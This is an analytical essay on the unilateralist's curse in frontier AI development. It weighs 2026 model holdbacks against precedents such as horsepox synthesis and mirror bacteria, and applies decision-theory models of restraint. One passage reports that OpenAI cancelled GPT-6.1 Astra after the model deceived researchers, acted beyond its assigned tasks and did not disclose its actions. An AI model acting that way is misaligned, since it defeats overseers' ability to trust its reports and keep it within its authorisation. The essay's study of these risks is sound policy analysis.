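Nobody has measured how much the developers' errors overlap. If half the variance in ten developers' errors were shared, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about the same as with four or five independent developers when the true value of launching is −1, or six when it is −2. On that guess, there are roughly twice as many companies as independent judgements.

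Only two governments have authority over all nine developers, since the five largest are American and the four close followers are Chinese. In the United States, a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The framework therefore does not cover releases that a single developer can make and no one can undo.

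Links between companies can also spread caution. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" on AI progress that developers would pass only once they understood how their models behave. OpenAI published figures on its training progress at the same time, and Altman hoped the field would agree. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), which reproduces Altman's post, is openly scornful of such warnings. If the leading developers reach the same view for the same reasons, they can slow down together, which ten independent judges would be unlikely to do by chance.

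### Two models held back in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model, so events offer a limited test of whether somebody else fills the gap.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. AISI attributed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed to Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 23 April, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to customers, who could build it into their own software. So a rival offered a model with a comparable jump within weeks, although AISI did not rank the two in its analysis. Because GPT-5.5 was closed, OpenAI could still monitor users, block requests and withdraw the model.

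OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.5 before it could know how Anthropic would handle Mythos Preview. The release of GPT-5.5 shows how close the two companies were, but not that OpenAI acted because Anthropic held back.

Open-weight developers took longer. In August Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, at defending computer systems. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights, added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a short item from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as saying that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds before.

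In mid-October, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability. It was about as capable as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier, which, counting back from August, means January or February, before the April jump. By this measure, open-weight models had not matched Mythos Preview half a year after Anthropic restricted it, which conflicts somewhat with Z.ai's claim.

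Z.ai's safeguards didn't last long, because they lose most of their effect once the weights are public. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment came only about two months after Z.ai announced the delay.

OpenAI's case was different because the company objected to how the model behaved. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was expected to be much better at working without human help, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model shirked fewer tasks than before but fell short on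 staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

OpenAI itself was the next company to go ahead, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on a test of AI agents called Agents' Last Exam, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for hacking risk and "high" for biological and chemical risk. It was also the company's first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The filters are weak evidence that the company had fixed the original problem, because they deal with what customers ask for and OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 over what the model did without being asked.

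Holding back GPT-6.1 therefore kept one faulty model from the public and delayed its successor by weeks, without any rival having to replace it. Anthropic's restriction kept Mythos Preview's abilities from most people for longer, because open-weight developers lagged, but it did not keep a comparable closed model off the market.

In both cases the company had already trained the model, so neither shows what would happen if a leading developer declined to build one. Axios's sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The closest example is Anthropic's decision to postpone training a recent model while it strengthened its security, but the company still intended to go ahead.

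## What happened when many could have gone ahead with other technologies

The AI models held back in 2026 provide only a few months of evidence, but biology and climate engineering have longer records. Despite strong objections, people have made synthetic horsepox virus and gene-edited babies, and have privately released small amounts of sulphur. Nobody has produced a verified human clone or a mirror bacterium.

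### Horsepox

A worldwide vaccination campaign wiped out smallpox by 1980, and the virus should now exist only in two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, made a related virus, horsepox, from scratch. Horsepox does not make people ill, but the same approach could help someone recreate smallpox. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company that hoped to sell horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. The made-to-order genetic material cost about $100,000, according to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018).

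Evans sat on the World Health Organization (WHO) committee that oversees research on the remaining smallpox stocks. He told its members about the finished virus in an unscheduled talk in November 2016. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist attending his first meeting, called it "a unilateral act". Evans says he told a WHO working group in 2015 that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in making a pox virus.

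Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether making horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He applied the curse to 100 imaginary scientists who each decide, in good faith, whether making horsepox would benefit humanity. Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, quotes this argument. The psychologists Lewis and colleagues also use horsepox as an example.

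The real number of capable scientists was probably well below 100. Noyce and Evans (2018) write in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that the work takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. If each capable scientist had a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be about 63% with 100 scientists and about 10% with ten.

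Expert opinion was divided, and most of the objections came after the work was complete. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the benefits did not justify the dangers, and was one of several people who wrote to the journal asking it not to publish. Publication also required only one journal to agree. Lentzos reports that two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018. PLOS One's review panel of about seven people discussed it by email for a couple of weeks and consulted no outside security experts. Every panel member who gave a view thought the scientific value outweighed the risk. The chair was a poxvirus researcher who knew Evans well, so the panel may have shared some of his assumptions.

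Commercial incentives make this an imperfect example of the curse. The US government gives companies that develop certain medical defences a voucher for faster drug review, which they can sell, potentially for hundreds of millions of dollars. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a natural sample of horsepox, which Evans says it would have supplied for research, but he feared that the sample's origins might restrict commercial use. Seth Lederman, who heads Tonix, told NPR that he learned of the sample only in 2017 and would not have wanted a synthetic virus had he known that a natural one was available. If so, telling him about the sample could have stopped the project, as one would expect if it were an honest mistake. However, Lederman has since come to see commercial advantages in the synthetic version.

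Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, explains that the vaccine plan also depended on four assumptions: that modern smallpox vaccine descends from horsepox, that the ancestor is safer, that existing vaccines are not safe enough, and that buyers want a new one. All four had to be true for the plan to deliver its full benefit, and he found the case for each weak. If each independently had a 50% chance of being true, all four would be true only about 6% of the time. An optimist who found each assumption plausible could easily overrate the plan.

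WHO ended Evans's membership of the smallpox committee in 2017, after he declared his relationship with Tonix. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had made vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, and hardly anyone seemed to notice, according to Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*. The US government made its voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic genetic material a condition of research funding, then reversed that decision in mid-2025, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Nobody is publicly known to have recreated smallpox, so the harm so far is an added risk that no one can measure.

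Evans told NPR that "someone had to bite the bullet and do this". Noyce and Evans wrote more broadly that "all attempts to oppose technological advances have failed over centuries". They also claimed that few people have the necessary skills, which weakens this defence, because the fewer people who could have made the virus, the more their own choice mattered.

The horsepox synthesis closely resembles the release of an open-weight model, because a privately funded team finished the work before most outsiders could object, and publication was irreversible. It is a poor parallel to training a frontier model, which costs many thousands of times as much.

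### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that was then about six years old. Nobody has counted the teams that could have done the same, but many laboratories could edit embryos and many fertility clinics could implant them.

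Opposition to implanting edited embryos was wide and explicit. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. Chinese guidelines also forbade the practice. He Jiankui worked largely in secret, and told a second summit in Hong Kong that he was proud of the result. He overestimated the benefit, since doctors already had reliable ways to stop a father with HIV from passing it to his child.

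In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, whose project led to the birth of three gene-edited children, to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and no birth followed. No birth from another team's edited embryos has been verified. Rules and near-universal disapproval did not stop He Jiankui, but they seem to have helped prevent other teams from following him.

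He Jiankui was isolated, which limits the comparison with AI. His act affected three children directly, and a court could punish him without giving up anything it valued. A frontier developer works in the open with thousands of staff and usually has its government's support. Unlike his experiment, a published AI model can also spread without anyone repeating the original work.

### Balloons of sulphur

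In 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released balloons in Mexico that each carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide. His company, Make Sunsets, then sold "cooling credits" for such flights. Almost anyone with a weather balloon could have done this. Many climate scientists condemned the flights, and in January 2023 Mexico said that it would ban such experiments. The company continued its flights in the United States.

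Researchers at Harvard, by contrast, asked for permission. They spent years planning a small stratospheric experiment, put it to an advisory committee, and abandoned it in 2024 after objections from groups including the Sámi people of northern Europe. The group that hadn't asked went ahead. Companies that say their own restraint would leave AI to less careful builders are worried about this kind of outcome.

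Make Sunsets' balloons did not cool the planet. Cooling the world by a degree would take millions of tonnes of sulphur a year, delivered by a fleet of aircraft that other countries could see. In Weitzman's theory and in the laboratory game that Abatayo and colleagues ran, each country or player can change the temperature alone, which a balloon company can't do. Someone will always release sulphur, but it doesn't follow that someone will always run a geoengineering programme.

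The same distinction applies to AI. Somebody will always train a small model, but that is little evidence of who could build a system far beyond today's best. The two cases differ once the work is complete, because sulphur falls out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while a trained model lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy.

### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Many people expected a cloned baby to follow soon. In 2001, the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos announced a plan to produce one. In December 2002, Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, claimed that a cloned baby had been born. None of them produced evidence of a cloned child.

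Public and scientific opinion was overwhelmingly against human reproductive cloning, and dozens of countries banned it. The United Nations failed to agree a binding treaty against it because governments that also wanted to ban cloning for research would not accept a narrower one. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The United States still has no federal law that specifically bans reproductive cloning. The restraint has nevertheless lasted 29 years.

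How much the absence of human cloning tells us depends on when it became feasible. If there had been a 10% chance each year that somebody would succeed, the probability of 29 years without success would be about 5%, so the annual chance was probably lower. But nobody had cloned a monkey by Dolly's method until Chinese researchers reported it in 2018, and they needed 21 surrogate mothers to get two surviving babies. If human cloning became feasible only then, the probability of eight years without success would be 43% at the same 10% rate, which is weak evidence of restraint.

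Companies still clone livestock and pets for paying customers, and researchers have cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. People held back from one use, cloning to produce a child, which carried a high risk of dead or damaged babies and offered would-be parents little that other fertility treatments did not. No similar line separates a forbidden use of AI from the profitable ones, because much of what would make a system dangerous, such as working for days without supervision, is what customers pay for.

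### Mirror bacteria

Most of the molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the reversed forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread beyond control. In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

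No one can build mirror bacteria yet. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) puts the capability at least a decade away and says it would take large investments and major technical advances. Mirror bacteria therefore provide no evidence so far about what happens when many actors could go ahead, but they do show how enthusiasts can change their minds before that point. Several of the 38 scientists had once seen mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal, and their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. In the model of the curse, pooling evidence should have this effect on honest optimists.

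It is less clear whether everyone has stopped. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning did not believe anyone was still actively trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders had refused to pay for such work. However, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues write in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study from July 2026, that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. They expect that some scientists may go ahead because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk, which are the estimation errors that drive the curse. Containment might also become impossible once the first experiment succeeds.

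The barriers to mirror life put up in 2025 and 2026 are mostly voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and pledges by scientists and funders as a step towards stronger government action. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to ECOticias. Deciding where to stop is also hard, because mirror molecules may make useful drugs and other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. BBC Science Focus reported in July that some experts fear combining the two lines of research could help a terrorist, a rogue state or a curious scientist. Some researchers want to prohibit a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery, while discussion continues over which other steps to avoid.

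Mirror bacteria resemble the worst forecasts about AI in that the harm could not be undone and people who had worked towards the goal have warned against it, but they differ in the reward they offer. The Carnegie Endowment notes that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria appear to offer no substantial benefit. In Tan's race model, nobody has a reason to go first if the prize is worthless, however many rivals there are. Kalra and colleagues therefore advise the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. That advice would be much harder to accept if coming second meant losing something of value, as a state might believe if it came to see mirror life as a usable weapon.

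### What separates the cases

| Case | Cost of one success | Could the actor hide it? | Reward for being first | Law at the time | Could one success cause the main harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsepox | About $100,000 for materials | Yes, until it was finished | A possible vaccine and a valuable voucher | Legal in Canada | Yes, once published |
| Gene-edited babies | Within reach of a small team | Yes, until after the birth | Scientific fame | Forbidden, with unclear penalties | Only to the children |
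| Sulphur balloons | Very low | No need, since the company advertised | Publicity and small sales | No specific ban | No |
| Human cloning | Many failed pregnancies | With difficulty | Fame, with few customers | Banned in dozens of countries | Only to the child and mother |
| Mirror bacteria | Large investment over a decade or more | Unclear | Little beyond scientific curiosity | Mostly voluntary limits | Possibly, and irreversibly |

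These five cases differ in too many ways to establish which factor matters most, but they count against some simple explanations. Legal penalties poorly explain why somebody went ahead in three cases and nobody did in the other two. He Jiankui broke existing rules, while nobody has cloned a baby in the United States, where no federal law specifically forbids it. Fame doesn't explain the difference either, since the first human clone would have made its creator at least as famous as the first edited baby did. Secrecy helped in two of the three cases where somebody went ahead, but in the third, Make Sunsets wanted attention.

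The severity of the possible harm doesn't match the pattern well either. The danger of the horsepox work was that a third party might later misuse the method, which made it easy for Evans and the journal's panel to discount. Mirror bacteria would themselves be dangerous, and scientists who had wanted to make them found that harder to dismiss.

The clearest difference is how easily a small team could succeed with skills it already had. A few determined people could manage horsepox synthesis, embryo editing or balloon flights. Cloning a person would have taken a series of visible failures, and no one can currently make mirror bacteria. By this measure, building frontier AI, which costs billions of dollars a year, is one of the difficult cases. Matching last year's frontier is much cheaper, and releasing a model's weights costs almost nothing.

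### The technologies nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and AI governance, has described a selection problem that affects any list of this kind. People remember the weapons that states built and the arms control that failed. Technologies that someone proposed and then dropped get little attention, if anyone recorded them at all. When historians find one, they may assume that it was never workable and that its sponsors would otherwise have raced to build it. We therefore tend to underestimate how often people hold back.

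Suppose, for illustration, that people seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 50 and abandoned 50. If historians know about 90% of those built but only 20% of those abandoned, the record contains 45 that were built and 10 that were abandoned. Judging by that record, people would seem to go ahead 82% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

Maas's own candidate counterexamples vary in strength. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. These abandoned programmes count against the idea that states never give up something valuable,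 but they don't refute the many-actors premise, because other states had already built the bomb. The unbuilt ten-gigaton bomb is a better counterexample.

Hidden projects distort the record in the opposite direction. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran a very large programme to make them. A historian writing in 1980 could have counted the Soviet Union as a case of restraint. Historians today may be making the same mistake about any technology that a small group can develop in secret.

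Some apparent restraint is also a lack of means or motive. If 30 of the 50 abandoned technologies in the example could never have worked, people went ahead with 50 of the 70 workable ones, or 71%. Maas accepts that cost or doubts about feasibility explain some of his cases, but he finds others in which treaty commitments, public pressure or fear of the risks seems to have mattered.

Some recent events support the worry that restraint lasts only while a technology is immature or unprofitable. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, raised about $30 million to research embryo editing, seven years after scientists condemned He Jiankui. The company says it will not proceed to a birth unless the research shows that embryo editing is safe. In the same year Stardust, which is developing particles to reflect sunlight, raised $60 million in the hope of selling its technology to governments. Neither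 company has broken the restraint, but both now have investors who stand to gain if it ends.

Nuclear power is evidence against the strongest version of this worry. It was mature and useful when American utilities stopped ordering new reactors in the late 1970s, and they ordered almost none for the next three decades. Rising costs, partly due to regulation, explain much of this. Other countries kept building reactors, so these pressures held the technology back in one of its leading countries without stopping it worldwide.

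Maas thinks that AI lacks several of the features that made earlier restraint easier. Projects were easier to give up when their payoff was distant and uncertain, they yielded no profitable products along the way, a single institution controlled them, or the public disliked them. AI developers sell each generation of models while they train the next, and several companies control the work. The scientists who oppose mirror life are trying to act before anyone can make it or earn money from it. With AI, that is still possible only for systems that nobody has trained yet, and revenue from existing models is already funding their development.

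## What "someone else will" implies for one developer's choice

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, where every actor wants only what is best for everyone, being sure that somebody else will build advanced AI gives a developer no reason to build it too.

If somebody else launches the project, the developer's choice changes nothing. If nobody else does, the developer's choice decides whether the project happens, and the others' restraint suggests that the developer has overestimated its value. If the others act on their honest judgement, a confident prediction that one of them will go ahead strengthens this evidence, because the more likely they were to launch a good project, the more their restraint counts against this one.

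### Shading an estimate

Bid shading, which auction bidders use to avoid the winner's curse, deals with the same problem. Suppose a company's geologists value an oilfield at $100 million, but the company would lower that to $80 million if it learned that nine rivals' estimates were all lower than its own. It should then bid no more than $80 million from the start.

An actor that could launch a project alone can lower its estimate in the same way. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which true values and errors both follow the standard normal distribution. An estimate must then exceed 0.54 with two actors, or 1 with four, for the project to look good even if everyone else judged it bad.

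For a lone actor with an estimate of x, the best guess at the true value is x/2, because the evidence and the prior expectation of zero deserve equal weight. That is positive whenever x is, so the threshold for acting is 0. With two actors, the threshold T is the estimate at which the project is worth nothing on average, given that the other actor's estimate was too low for it to act:

E[V | own estimate = T, other's estimate < T] = 0

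If an actor could see both estimates, its best guess would be their sum divided by three. So at the threshold, the other's unseen estimate has to average −T to cancel the actor's own. This happens when T is 0.54, because an actor with that estimate who knows only that the other's is lower should expect the other's to be about −0.54.

These thresholds assume independent errors. If the two actors share half the variance of their errors, each learns less from the other's restraint, and the threshold falls from 0.54 to about 0.39. If they share all of it, the threshold is 0, as for a lone actor. Developers that learn from the same staff and published methods share some of their errors, so they need to raise their thresholds less than one would calculate from the number of companies alone.

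The thresholds also treat a missed benefit as no worse than an equal harm. A footnote to *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* describes three scientists whose impressions are right 60% of the time, and for whom missing a good paper would be nine times as bad as publishing a harmful one. If a scientist with a favourable impression knows that the other two have unfavourable ones, the paper is only 40% likely to be good, but she should still publish it. Somebody who thinks delaying AI would do vastly more harm than a mistake could reason the same way, while somebody who fears extinction would need a far higher threshold than those Bostrom and colleagues give.

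Nobody can put a number on the value of advanced AI, so the thresholds are more useful for showing which way to adjust a decision than as a rule. In similarly general terms, Armstrong advises large technology companies to take the curse into account by not trusting their first judgement, though they need not abandon the product. A large company can put a product in front of so many people at once that governments may be unable to regulate it away later, even if it harms a large group. Smaller companies have less need for this caution, because regulators can more easily correct their mistakes.

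### Four developers

Suppose four developers could each build a system, and one of them estimates its value at +1. If that developer ignored the others, it would expect a true value of 0.5 and build the system. Suppose the other three simply follow their own estimates.

| What the other three do | Chance | Average true value in that case | What the developer's launch changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one goes ahead | 91% | +0.59 | Nothing |
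| All three hold back | 9% | −0.40 | It launches a project that loses 0.40 on average |

A developer who says "someone else will" would be right 91% of the time. But going ahead still has an expected value of about −0.04, because the developer's launch changes the outcome only in the other 9% of cases, and in those the project is usually bad. The project looks good overall, but mostly because of cases where somebody else would launch it anyway. If its rivals are naive, the developer would need an estimate of about 2.5 to justify going ahead.

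If all four developers shade their estimates, each needs an estimate of only 1 to launch, because a rival with a high threshold may hold back even when it is mildly optimistic, so its restraint is weaker evidence against the project. Shading cuts the chance of a launch from 50% to 9% for a system with a true value of −1, but only from 99.9% to 94% for one with a true value of +1. Averaged over all the projects they might face, four naive developers gain 0.23 per project, a single developer gains 0.28, and four that shade gain 0.33. The extra developers therefore improve the result only if each allows for the others.

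### Who builds it, and when

Few developers rely only on the prediction that someone else will build advanced AI. Most also argue that it matters who builds it. The unilateralist's curse model leaves this out because it gives the project the same value whoever launches it. Amodei, for example, rejects the picture of AI development as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

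He is surely right that how a developer builds AI affects the risk. "Someone else will" then becomes part of a real argument that it is better for this developer to build it than for someone else to.

If it matters who builds AI, it also matters when they build it, because a system built after three more years of safety research may be worth more than the same system built now.

With both included, going ahead is better than holding back if

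(1 − q)(A − S) > qL

where q is the chance that nobody else would go ahead and L is the expected loss if the developer launches alone. A is the improvement it makes by being among the builders, and S is the harm it does by making all of them hurry. In the example with four developers, q is 0.09 and L is 0.40, so A only has to exceed S by about 0.04, on a scale where a typical estimation error is 1.

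The argument appeals to developers because, when others are very likely to build anyway, almost any net advantage is enough to justify joining them. It is also fragile, because almost any net disadvantage is enough to rule joining out. No developer could measure a difference of 0.04, so each has to rely on its own opinion of whether joining improves matters.

People also tend to overstate A by comparing the careful developer with the careless one, as if the first replaced the second, but a new company usually joins the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's system would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and the newcomer's only 10%, and that the newcomer has a one in four chance of building first. Its entry lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. But if its entry also makes everyone hurry, adding three percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk is 20.5%, slightly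 higher than if the newcomer had stayed out.

### Everyone's favourite candidate

The curse also applies to a developer's opinion of itself. Suppose four developers are equally safe, and each is as likely to overrate as to underrate its own safety relative to the rest. There is a 94% chance that at least one of them believes it is safer than the others, and the most confident of the four will typically overrate its safety by about one standard error. In Tan's race model, each side's belief that it is the safer one gives it a reason to deploy first. People who found a company to make AI safer are likely to be those who rate their own carefulness most highly, so they should lower that estimate as well.

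The industry's history fits this pattern. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. According to Fortune (2023), he had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google but later complained about what OpenAI had become. Hagy (2023), also in Fortune, wrote that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were therefore racing each other to build a superintelligence that shares human interests.

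The reasoning that justified OpenAI also justified its rivals xAI and Anthropic, and at most one of these companies can be the safest. That doesn't prove that any founder was wrong. Anthropic might be more careful than OpenAI, just as OpenAI might have been more careful than Google. But a founder's confidence is poor evidence that their company is more careful, since all the founders were confident.

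### Influence from the frontier

The best evidence for the argument is that rivals sometimes copy a leader's good practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". After Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India. A research institute or campaign group might have proposed the idea, but without a frontier model of its own, it could not have made the same commitment or put OpenAI in the position of having to match it.

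It is harder to say how much of this is Anthropic's doing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July, well before Amodei's essay, that Altman was already saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The breach of Hugging Face had shaken him, and he said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. OpenAI researchers had also signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The accident and OpenAI's own staff had therefore moved the company some way before Anthropic spoke up. Anthropic's influence is most visible in the specific promise about evaluators, which had not yet been fulfilled.

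Influence over other companies also doesn't extend easily to governments. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes that Hassabis, Altman and Musk supported Amodei's proposal. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto concluded that the slowdown wasn't going to happen. If the danger comes partly from rivalry between states, a company that sets a good example within its industry does little to reduce that part.

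Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and that competition for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown for everyone would tend to preserve its lead. Amodei could be sincere and still have strong motives, which he might not notice, to overrate the benefits of Anthropic being ahead.

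A leading developer might also influence others by stopping. If a company gave up billions of dollars in revenue because it thought its next model was too dangerous, its rivals, investors and governments would have strong evidence that the danger was real. Nobody knows how they would react, since no leading developer has done this. People who say that one developer would achieve nothing by stopping alone usually overlook this possible influence and consider only the work that rivals would take over.

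The argument is also stronger for continuing to run a company than for founding one. A company that never starts adds nothing to the race and needs no influence over it. A company that leads the field has already sped up its rivals, and its staff would probably join them if it closed. Closing would undo only part of the harm and would give up the company's influence. That can be a good reason to continue, but any founder whose company takes the lead will have it, even if the argument for founding it was weak.

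On the present evidence, a careful developer can improve its rivals' safety practices. Nobody has shown whether this improvement outweighs the extra hurry the developer causes. The companies with the most information about this also have the most to gain from the answer.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons the same way

So far the developer has treated the other developers' decisions as fixed. But if they are similar to it and are weighing the same argument, its decision may indicate how the others will decide. On this view, it should ask which rule it would want every such developer to follow.

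Actors who share the same aims lose nothing by this change of perspective. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) considers actors who want the same outcome, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. Because they are identical, they all settle on the same strategy. The paper proves that the best strategy for all of them to share is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single actor can do better by departing from it. In the four-developer example, an actor reaches the same answer by asking "what rule should we all follow?" as by asking "what should I do, given that the others use a threshold of 1?"

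There can also be bad equilibria. If all four developers launch regardless of their evidence, none has a reason within the model to hold back alone, even if all four privately believe the project is terrible, because the other three will launch anyway. Each can truthfully say that someone else would have launched, which makes this the clearest case in which that claim is true but acting on it is still a mistake. Only a developer that asks what all four should do would see that always launching is a disaster.

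The two questions can have different answers when developers are rivals. Axios describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everybody held back. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that sufficiently similar reasoners should hold back even then, because they will all make the same choice, which means either everyone goes ahead or nobody does. He called this superrationality.

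Critics reply that a developer's choice doesn't cause its rivals' choices, however alike they are, so a developer that holds back after its rivals have made up their minds only falls behind. Philosophers still disagree about which side is right. The developers are also far from identical, and small differences matter when there are several of them. If each of three rivals has an independent 80% chance of making the same choice as a fourth developer, all three will do so only about half the time. Coordination doesn't require developers to trust that their rivals think alike. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July petition, told Axios that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

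The policy question is useful even to someone who rejects superrationality, because it means judging an argument by what would happen if everyone entitled to use it did so. Four developers can all say, "Others will build it, and we are safer than they are." If they all act on it, all four build, and in a greater hurry, though at most one of them is right about being the safest. A better rule would be for a developer to build only if outsiders, judging all developers by the same standard, rated it clearly safer than those who would go ahead anyway. Few companies could pass that test. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would check safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. They could supply some of the evidence if they were free to compare the companies and publish the results.

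## Shared decision rules and the objections to them

Bostrom and colleagues proposed the principle of conformity as a general answer to the curse. It is based on the question of which rule every similar developer should follow. Under it, anyone who acts for the common good and could launch or block a project alone should become less likely to do so, by an amount that would leave the group launching neither too many projects nor too few if everyone did the same.

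The principle of conformity sets a goal but doesn't specify how to reach it. Actors can share their evidence until they agree, or each can raise its own threshold for acting, as bid shading suggests. They can also hand over the decision while keeping their opinions, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They can then still believe in the project and argue for it in public.

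### Five rules

The most thorough rule is to pool all the evidence and act on the group's best joint estimate. This requires the actors to find one another and talk at length, and sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous to share, as when scientists are deciding whether to publish a way of making a virus spread through the air. Even after sharing their evidence, the actors may not agree. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know one another's conclusions, cannot keep disagreeing. But real people start from different beliefs and often still disagree when they all know the same facts.

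A cruder rule lets the tallest person who could launch the project decide, while everyone else holds back. Because height has nothing to do with judgement, the decision no longer falls to whoever has the most favourable estimate. The rule requires no discussion beyond agreeing on who is tallest. However, it doesn't protect against that person's own mistakes, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that any group would adopt it.

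Actors can also defer to existing laws and customs, which may already have public support. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such information and seek outside advice. The horsepox paper shows a weakness of this approach, because each journal screened papers separately and the most willing one could decide for all of them.

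Under the fourth rule, actors press for a majority vote among those able to launch the project and obey the result. Under the fifth, which needs no communication, an actor imagines such a vote and goes ahead only if it expects that most would vote in favour.

Bostrom and colleagues compare several of these rules for a group of five. The table uses their assumptions that projects' true values and the errors in estimating them both follow a standard normal distribution. An actor who always knew each project's true value would gain 0.40 per project on average.

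| Rule | What it needs | Chance of launch at −1 | Chance of launch at +1 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | Nothing | 58% | Over 99.9% | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | Agreement on who is tallest | 16% | 84% | 0.28 |
| Each raises its threshold to 1.13 | Knowing how many others there are and how much they err | 8% | 95% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | A ballot that everyone obeys | 3% | 97% | 0.35 |
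| Pooled evidence | Full and honest exchange | 1% | 99% | 0.36 |

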